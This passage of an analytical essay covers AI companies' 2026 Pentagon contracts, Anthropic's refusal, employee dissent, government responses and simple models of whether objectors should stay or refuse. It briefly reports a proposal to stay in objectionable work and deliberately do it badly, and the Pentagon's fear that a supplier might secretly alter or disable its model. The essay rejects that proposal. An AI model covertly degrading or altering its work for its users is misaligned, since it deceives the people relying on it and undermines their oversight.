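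The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to conditions. One is that the models "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This condition is narrower than it seems, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean that a person approves each strike. A weapon that satisfied the directive would probably satisfy the condition.

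The surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with existing law, so it did not rule out buying personal records without a warrant, a practice Amodei had objected to the day before. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, later recalled in the newsletter Transformer that some analysts had found wide loopholes in OpenAI's wording.

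OpenAI said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, which a company can't do merely because an agency has broken a surveillance law elsewhere. It also said the contract held the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if the government later loosened them. But in the clauses OpenAI published, only the sentence about testing weapons gives a date for the directive it cites. The sentence about human control gives no date, so loosening the directive might loosen the contract too.

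On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their deal that bars the military from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system to spy on Americans at home, including by tracking them with "commercially acquired" personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the system without a separate agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that the original deal had led to dissent among OpenAI's staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

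This was the clearest concession any of the companies is known to have won, and it closed much of the gap Amodei had described. The word "intentionally" leaves part of that gap open, because an analyst searching a purchased database for foreigners could pull up Americans' records by accident. OpenAI could get the change because it had a contract to amend. But it had signed that contract without the change three days earlier, and the public dispute over Anthropic seems the most likely reason both sides revised it.

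OpenAI had a better argument about its technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that the company controls and updates, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help oversee them. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its bans, so OpenAI's claim to have stronger protections than Anthropic's old contract provided is plausible.

The company also argued that running its models only in the cloud made fully autonomous weapons impossible, because such a weapon would need a model on board. This restriction gives up less than it seems to, since a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run inside a drone. A model in a data centre can still propose targets for people to approve, and according to the Wall Street Journal, American commanders used Claude to help identify targets in Iran.

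### Google, xAI and the rest

Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", but states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. Lawyers distinguish "should not" from "shall not", and experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect these limits.

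Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read Google's terms as also requiring the company to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He found no such duty in the public part of OpenAI's contract, but cautioned that less of that contract had been published and that the rest might weaken OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to everyone. Either the Pentagon didn't offer them to Google or Google didn't insist on them.

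| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the limits it would not drop) | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance | Rules trained into the model, but no view of how the military used it |
| OpenAI (after 2 March) | None where law or policy requires human control | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI |
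| Google | "Should not" without appropriate oversight | "Should not" | Google must adjust them on request |

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the model Grok, also accepted "all lawful use", according to Nolan. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI (DW). The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added Oracle to the list and quoted the phrase "lawful operational use". Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reported that one contractor, which it did not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The blogger thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* had called "all lawful use" highly unusual language when the Pentagon pressed it on Anthropic,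 but by May it was close to standard.

Google's leaders had reason to sign. They had seen the government designate Anthropic, and Google, with far more government business, would have had more to lose. They could also argue that a lone refusal was less likely to change anything because their rivals had already accepted the same phrase. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

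### Paid to advise

The companies had more access to the Pentagon than the public knew. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet sued to obtain. In agreements from July 2025, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic promised to "inform" the Pentagon's AI strategy by giving feedback on its plans, forecasting risks from future models and taking part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on missions, threats and plans. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. The Pentagon also planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, which OpenAI expected to be an important forum.

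Earlier scientists lost this sort of access by objecting. Anthropic had it for months before the dispute but didn't persuade the Pentagon to keep the two limits. The released records don't show that any of the other three companies changed a military decision either.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the commands that run operations. They might notice a bad use and object to it. They might also spend their time getting the software to do more, as Google's engineers did on Project Maven. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

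Two of the documents seemed to show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to make its model refuse fewer military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. If so, OpenAI may have privately talked the Pentagon out of an important request, a kind of success outsiders rarely see. The Pentagon may equally have dropped the idea for its own reasons.

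Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the whole arrangement. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessors to do it instead. Garwin could tell a president that an aircraft was a bad idea partly because his employer, IBM, wasn't building it, whereas an AI company advising on military AI usually sells the products it is advising on.

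### Letters and resignations

Employees had tried to prevent companies from undercutting one another. In February, about 800 people at Google and 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter backing Anthropic's limits, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that the Pentagon was pressuring each company by making it fear that another would give in. OpenAI reached its agreement hours after Trump's order against Anthropic, which was close to what they had warned about.

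Their reasoning was sound up to a point. When the West German physicists refused together in 1957, their government could rely on American warheads. In early 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon had only four companies under contract for the most advanced models, and a refusal by all four would have left it without a good substitute for a while. But xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, so the Pentagon would have had one supplier even if the other three had refused together. The government had also threatened to compel Anthropic by law, and could have threatened the others in the same way.

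In April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, wrote to Pichai asking Google to refuse all classified work, which went further than Anthropic had. Classified networks are isolated from the internet, so Google would not be able to see what the Pentagon asked Gemini to do, and the signers thought any limit would rest on trust. Reports that Google had signed an agreement with the Pentagon appeared within about a day. The letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, roughly 0.5 per cent of the workforce, compared with nearly 5 per cent for the Maven letter in 2018.

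A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that after 2018 the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google never announced its agreement with the Pentagon to staff, and one researcher said that many colleagues didn't know it existed. In early May, DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise over military contracts (Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The vote gives them a more durable base than a petition, but it came after Google had signed the agreement.

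Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in early March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She said she respected Altman and was proud of what they had built, and the company replied that its agreement was a workable path with clear limits (Michigan Public (2026)). She left several days after OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance clause, so her resignation can't have caused that change, though the earlier protests and boycott might have.

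### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner's account gives the most detail about what an employee could do from inside. In January he tried to get Google to drop its contracts with immigration enforcement agencies, and in February he turned to the Pentagon talks. He thought Google could easily replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal without limits. On 9 March Dean publicly joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic.

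The New York Times reported that month that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the brief had added to their fear that it would back out again. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate. Google's first refusal still reduced those officials' trust in it eight years later, but not enough for Google to lose the work, and it signed seven weeks after the brief.

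He had also written a 25-page alternative. Transformer reported that experts in military and surveillance law had praised it. The alternative would have banned choosing targets without human control and profiling people indiscriminately, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two members from Google's cloud business, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled the reviewers, but a yearly report would have disclosed this to the AI staff.

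Turner discussed the plan with Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the plan to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they never did. Turner left after Google signed. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

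Hassabis has defended staying involved, arguing that Google needs to work with democratic governments. He thinks formal oversight boards would probably fail under pressure and that a trusted person with a say in decisions may do better. Turner answered that the people with a say at Google had not obtained a single binding limit. Turner has a stake in the dispute and couldn't see what executives said to the Pentagon in private, but the reported contract terms support him on this point. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to quit is a guess, since there is no sign that Dean made the threat.

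Turner did give Google credit for withdrawing from a bid for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers can reject a specific project like that one, but they have no specific projects to review once the company has agreed to "any lawful purpose" on a network it can't see. Staff who want to influence military work from inside may therefore have their last good chance when the company negotiates the general contract.

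### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in defence and intelligence, which Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them.

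The evidence tying these clauses to Anthropic's refusal is stronger than the evidence tying any other 2026 rule to a company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* calls the termination clause "largely considered a response" to the Anthropic dispute. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, writes there that the ban on disabling systems "cannot be read apart from the standoff". Anthropic's refusal very probably led the government to change its policy in a way that makes it harder for the next supplier to do what Anthropic did.

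The order also weakens the position of companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI had said that it kept full discretion over its filters and could update them itself. It now seems to need the government's consent to exercise that discretion, because a filter that blocks a request prevents a use, and a substantial update is a material change. Google had already agreed to adjust its filters on request. No public evidence shows that either company's advice shaped the order.

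There is still a good case for the order, since it answers the Pentagon's worry about depending on a tool that its maker could limit. Nguyen points out that the government is buying a technology it did not design and cannot copy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order on AI security as a turn towards caution after Trump's early deregulation. The memorandum requires testing and holds commanders responsible for lawful use. It also calls for a reserve of outside AI experts that agencies can call on, which could become a new route for technical advice.

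Trump settled little on Anthropic's two subjects, surveillance and autonomous weapons. He forbade "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not cover lawful purchases of Americans' data. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons but did not say whether to tighten or relax it. He also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had required a human in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

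### What Congress proposed

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules it proposed:

- People must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and stop it.
- The system must record how it selected its targets.
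- The Pentagon must test weapons under realistic conditions and keep a register of failures and near misses.
- No AI system may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) thought that important gaps in protecting civilians remained.

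Most of the text came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It also included large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) linked that bill's provision on "ultimate human responsibility" to the growing military use of AI. Anthropic's refusal may well have helped. Several senators introduced bills on the two subjects of the refusal within a few months of the dispute, and before then most of Congress had little interest in a contract clause about Claude.

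Some of the bill's content predates the refusal, however. The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the Pentagon's own directive, and members of both parties had proposed the nuclear ban in 2023. The timing suggests that the refusal helped move these ideas into the bill, but it doesn't show that the refusal was necessary. There is even less evidence that the companies that signed contributed.

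By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). That month the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to put strong limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A limit in law would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by switching companies.

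### Talks with China and at the United Nations

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The nearest precedent, Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, came before Anthropic's refusal and the other companies' classified contracts. No public evidence links the Shenzhen statements to the refusal or the contracts.

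On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Their experts have two years to produce a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that the governments had not decided whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a slower route to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

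The companies' choices in 2026 had no visible part in the international talks on autonomous weapons either. Governments had already been discussing the subject for 13 years. AI researchers campaigned publicly for a treaty during most of that time and probably helped to keep the talks going, but the talks began before their first large open letter in 2015. Even if the talks produce binding rules, the countries most able to build such weapons can decline to sign.

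## Weighing inside influence against refusal

OpenAI and Google got onto the Pentagon's classified networks in 2026 by accepting its contract terms, while Anthropic lost its place there because it insisted on two limits. The next company that objects to military work will have to accept or refuse without knowing how either choice will look in twenty years. Most of the arguments it will hear are older than AI and depend on a few quantities that people rarely state, such as how easily somebody else could do the work and how likely an insider is to speak up.

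### Arguments for staying

People who take part in work they dislike often say that somebody else would do it anyway. The evidence for this claim was fairly good in 2026. Sanders and Schneier's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) points out that users prefer the best model to the second or even the tenth best only about six times in ten. The Pentagon had also installed dozens of publicly available open-weight models, which it can run itself. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found that most commercial AI firms seemed willing to work with the Pentagon, despite the publicity over Project Maven.

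Taking a harmful job can still do harm even if someone else would otherwise have filled it. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having used an oversimplified version of the replaceability argument as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The employer may not find anyone else at the same pay, or may find someone less good at the work. If a refusal prevents only half the harm, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". An essay on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre objects that the argument "has no moral limit to what it can justify", since a person could say the same about working for the Nazis.

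One alternative to refusal is to stay in an objectionable job and deliberately do it badly. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) give similar advice to colleagues who can't avoid military funding, urging them to look for collective ways to sabotage military agendas. This is poor advice for an AI supplier. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on the fear that a company might secretly change its model, and one proven example would make that fear reasonable about every supplier.

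Staying also gives an expert better information. Patrick Blackett was still arguing against a British bomb in February 1947, a month after ministers had secretly ordered work on one. But suppliers don't always get that information. Anthropic couldn't see what officers typed into Claude Gov, and Google's employees expected to know as little about how Gemini was used. The argument applies best to people with clearances who work beside the users, as some of OpenAI's engineers now may.

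Well-informed people can also have financial interests in the technology they assess. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) reviews the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name about scientists in the nuclear debates of the 1960s. By Wilson's account, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin first sent Scientific American a draft that supported missile defence, and its editors steered them towards the famous article against it. Both men also had contracts with weapons makers, unknown to the activists who later took them as models. None of this affects the physics of how balloons confuse radar, but it is a good reason to ask insiders about their income before trusting their judgement on matters that outsiders can't check.

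### Who should decide

A company might be well informed and act ethically but still lack the legitimacy to set military policy. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson asked what standard should decide which uses are allowed, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Amodei holds no elected office. Thompson quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, who argued that simple-sounding limits conceal policy decisions. Someone has to decide what counts as "autonomous", or whether a carrier group off a hostile coast is there for defence. If the limits are in a contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions.

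Thompson also made a blunter argument, based on Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He reasoned that if AI is that powerful, a company that keeps the final say over it is building a rival to the armed forces, which no government will tolerate. He concluded that unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position, the government would destroy it or remove Amodei.

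Wiblin (2026), who presents 80,000 Hours' podcast, replied that predicting what a powerful government will do is different from justifying it. He also doubted that fear of private superweapons explained the Pentagon's behaviour, because a government with that fear would have made rules for the whole industry, whereas this one punished a single company and signed contracts with its rivals. Wiblin answered Luckey that undemocratic states are the ones that claim a right to make people offers they can't refuse. That claim is too strong, since democracies have conscripted soldiers, and Congress passed the Defense Production Act that Hegseth threatened to use. Wiblin also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to want AI companies to restrict military use as to want the military to use the tools however it liked. Although a poll isn't an election, this result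 makes it harder to call the limits undemocratic.

Luckey's argument is stronger against setting conditions than against refusing. A company that turns down a contract leaves the government free to buy from someone else or build its own system, while one that supplies a tool with limits keeps some control over an army that may come to depend on it. Anthropic had supplied its tool with limits, although the Pentagon had agreed to them beforehand. Sanders and Schneier thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to demand products that met its needs and for companies to decline. If the public finds a military use unacceptable, they argued, it should press for a law against it rather than rely on a corporate hero.

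### The effectiveness trap

Inside access gives experts influence only if they use it. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, tried to explain in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) why so many officials who doubted the war had said so little. In his account, an official's most valuable asset is "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that makes other people listen. Opposing a policy that powerful colleagues favour reduces it. So the official gives way on today's decision in order to be effective on a later one, and the same reasoning applies when the later decision comes.

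Thomson called this the "effectiveness" trap. Each silence is sensible by itself, because speaking would do immediate damage and looks unlikely to change the policy. But an official can go on like this for years without finding a decision worth the risk. Thomson noticed that the trap also caught senior men whose wealth and fame were secure, because they didn't want to lose their connection with power.

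Officials who did speak could become ineffective in another way. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, expressed doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to state his case at each stage of the escalation. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had given him a full hearing, but the escalation went ahead. Thomson, whose own boss called him his "favorite dove", named this "the domestication of dissenters". He allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier, a possibility that makes any such case hard to judge from outside.

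Some waiting is sensible, because an adviser who fights over everything soon loses influence. One way to tell patience from endless delay is to decide beforehand what would justify an open fight or a resignation, and to tell someone. George Kistiakowsky came close to setting such a condition in 1966, when he asked Robert McNamara whether the Vietnam barrier would be used to reduce the war, but he stayed for more than a year while the bombing kept growing. An AI company could make the same mistake by accepting broad terms now to keep its seat on a Pentagon working group, since every later objection would also put that seat at risk.

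### Arguments for refusing

An expert who takes part in a project lends it legitimacy. People who can't judge the technology themselves see that a knowledgeable person with a reputation to protect has joined, and conclude that the project must be acceptable, so officials have less explaining to do. The expert's private doubts don't weaken this effect, because nobody outside hears them. McNamara used seven scientists' names this way when he announced a missile defence that most of them had opposed. Thomson saw the White House give doubters the job of calming critics of the Vietnam War, because they were best able to do it. One colleague spent three-quarters of his working days on this. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

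By this argument, scrupulous people do the most to make a bad project look good. A company known for caring about safety reassures the public more than one that will sell to anybody. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia extend the point to universities, arguing that even military grants for basic research make close ties between academics and the armed forces seem normal.

An elected government can reply that its authority comes from voters, not from the approval of physicists or software companies. If every scrupulous expert stays away, less scrupulous ones will do the work, and the public may not notice any difference. The legitimacy argument is strong when officials advertise an expert's involvement, as with a famous scientist on a presidential panel, but weak when the contract is secret. Google never announced its classified agreement even to its own staff, so the agreement could have reassured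 few people.

An open refusal also gives others a limit they can copy. During the dispute, the legal journal Just Security argued that if other leading companies backed Anthropic, they would show that certain limits applied across the industry, but if they took advantage of its restraint, the Pentagon and every other powerful customer would learn that pressure works. Both happened to some extent, since OpenAI published similar prohibitions but took the contract. The refusal also showed officials what to forbid, and the June memorandum told agencies to avoid suppliers who could block a military use.

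Sanders and Schneier called Anthropic's stand "primarily posturing" because, they argued, a reputation as the trustworthy AI company was quite possibly worth more to it than the lost contracts. They wrote in early March, before the size of the penalties was clear, and Anthropic later claimed billions of dollars in lost business. Even if they were right about the motive, other companies and Congress could still copy Anthropic's limits.

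### A simple model

A small formula helps show what each side must believe. Suppose an expert or company objects to some work and cares only about the results. All the numbers in the table are invented and measure good or harm in points, as the objector judges it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of changing the policy | 100 |
| H | Harm done by the work | 40 |
| r | Replaceability: the chance that someone else does equivalent work | 0.9 |
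| a | Chance that staying changes the policy | 0.05 |
| b | Chance that refusing changes the policy | 0.03 |
| k | Chance that refusing costs the objector access | 0.5 |
| L | Value of the other decisions the objector could have influenced with that access | 4 |

The value of each course is then:

Staying = aV − (1 − r)H

Refusing = bV − kL

The term (1 − r)H is the harm that happens only because this objector did the work. When r is 0.9, other people would have done nine-tenths of the harm anyway, which leaves 4 points. Staying is therefore worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 − 4 = 1, and refusing is worth the same, 0.03 × 100 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 − 2 = 1.

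If r falls to 0.5, the objector becomes responsible for half the harm, and staying is worth 5 − 20 = −15. Refusing is still worth 1. For staying to be as good as refusing, an insider would need a 21 per cent chance of changing the policy, instead of 5 per cent. The case for staying therefore requires either high replaceability or great confidence in one's own influence.

More generally, staying is better when (a − b)V + kL is greater than (1 − r)H. With the invented numbers, r must be above 0.9. If the access matters more and L is 20 instead of 4, refusing is worth −7, and staying is better whenever r is above 0.7. The same reasoning can therefore support Garwin keeping his clearance, given his role in spy satellites and much else, and a professor with one small weapons grant giving it up.

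Thomson's trap affects a, the chance of changing the policy, which is the chance that the insider presses the objection multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if pressed. If a is 0.05, the insider might press it half the time and succeed in one in ten attempts. If they press it only one time in ten, a falls to 0.01 and staying is worth 1 − 4 = −3. An insider who would be just as quiet about everything else has also overestimated L, because by refusing they would lose only influence they were never going to use.

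A Pentagon official could use the same formula and honestly disagree about H. If the work saves soldiers' lives or deters a war, H is negative. If H is −40 and the other numbers stay the same, staying is worth 5 + 4 = 9. A low r is then a reason to take the job, because nobody else would do the good work. Many arguments that seem to be about influence are really about whether the work is harmful.

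### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for duty. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job in a laboratory that studies them. If George declines, someone who will pursue the research with more zeal will take the job. That person would do more harm than George, so r is above 1 and, by the formula, George should take the job. Williams thought this answer missed something about what it means for George to have convictions of his own. 80,000 Hours made a related point with a harsher example: it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. The federal prosecutor Hagan Scotten acted on a duty of this kind. A reader who accepts such duties will think some work is wrong at any value of r.

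A company also has to think about its staff. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* argued that Anthropic might hold out because it didn't need the Pentagon's money, its reputation for safety had helped it recruit excellent researchers, and Amodei faced pressure from employees to stand firm. Researchers who leave take their skills to a rival, which may reduce the company's influence in its other work. The effect of employee pressure varies a lot, though. Google gave way to its employees in 2018 but ignored them in 2026.

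Court precedent can help or hurt companies that refuse later. Wiblin thought Anthropic might win a ruling that protected the whole industry from this sort of pressure, and it won an injunction the day after he recorded his argument. Six months later, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Unless the full court reverses that ruling, the next company to refuse a contract term will be in a weaker legal position than Anthropic was.

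r and b are also linked, though the formula treats them as independent. Officials with several other suppliers can ignore a refusal, while those with none may have to negotiate, so a high r usually means a low b. If r falls to 0.5 and b therefore rises to 0.10, refusing is worth 10 − 2 = 8, compared with −15 for staying. However, a government that can't replace a supplier has more reason to compel it. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act while Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. One company's refusal may also make others more willing to refuse, which lowers r for all of them, but each company has to guess what the others will do.

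### Two companies

Suppose companies A and B can both do a piece of military work. The contract is worth 6 points, which they share equally if both accept. Each company thinks the work is harmful and counts the harm as a loss of 4 points to itself, whoever does the work. These numbers are invented too.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −4, B gets 2 |
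| **A accepts** | A gets 2, B gets −4 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B refuses, A gets 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets −1 by accepting and −4 by refusing. Whatever B does, A does better by accepting, and the same is true for B. So both accept and get −1 each, though each would have got 0 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such games, includes a test about two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In it, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit.

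The government can also make joint refusal unattractive. If it penalises each refuser by more than 1 point, both companies would rather accept together. OpenAI and Google could see from Anthropic's supply-chain designation what such a penalty might look like. Joint refusal is also less attractive if a third supplier may be ready to do the work. If the chance of that is t, refusing together is worth −4t to each company, which is better than the −1 from accepting together only when t is below one in four. By late February xAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording, and the Pentagon also had open-weight models, so for most uses a joint refusal by OpenAI and Google would probably have left them worse off than accepting.

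Accepting can also hurt a company if employees resign or customers leave, as OpenAI found. A loss of less than 2 points doesn't change either company's choice in the table. If the loss is 2.5 points and B refuses, A gets −0.5 by accepting, which is worse than refusing too. If B accepts, A gets −3.5 by accepting, which is still better than refusing alone. Each company therefore wants to do whatever the other does. (This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.) In this example, A should refuse if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to refuse. If the loss is above 3 points, each company should refuse regardless of what the other does.

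In the middle case, information about the other company can be enough to change the result. Employees provided this information in their joint letter of February 2026, telling each company's managers that staff at the other wanted the same limits. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported a second appeal, in which unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft asked those companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands if they, or the AI labs they invest in, signed further contracts.

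### Pledges, antitrust and law

A company can make accepting the contract less attractive to itself by making a promise that is hard to break. Google's 2018 weapons pledge was easy to break because it was only a published policy. A clause in the company's charter, or in its contracts with large civilian customers, would be harder to drop. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 points for each company would be enough. But a company that binds itself alone lets its rival have the contract, so each would want to see the other's commitment first.

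American antitrust law forbids many agreements between rivals, so companies that agreed to refuse together could be breaking it. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against about a hundred Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. A court might treat companies that refused on ethical grounds more leniently, since in 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants, but no company lawyer could be sure of that in advance. Employees can call for a joint refusal much more safely than their employers can arrange one.

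The companies have already faced this problem over a different subject. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that subscribers had sued the four companies over their leaders' support for slower AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explained that the four plaintiffs had built their complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A company that states its limits in public and hopes rivals will follow is probably acting legally, but its statements may still be cited in a complaint.

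Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law needs to change. A Lawfare article argued that legal uncertainty discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that Congress could protect this cooperation as it already protects sharing information about cyberattacks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thought existing routes gave companies more room than the debate suggested. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity. In October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called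 their request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. If the administration won't excuse an agreement about safety, it is very unlikely to excuse one aimed at the Pentagon.

A law against a particular military use would avoid most of these difficulties, because it would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers. No company would lose business to a less scrupulous rival by obeying it. It would also meet Thompson's and Luckey's objection, because elected officials would have made the decision. But general AI laws don't necessarily cover armies. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, noted that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely. Legislators would have to write the limits into defence law, and until they do, each company has to choose for itself.
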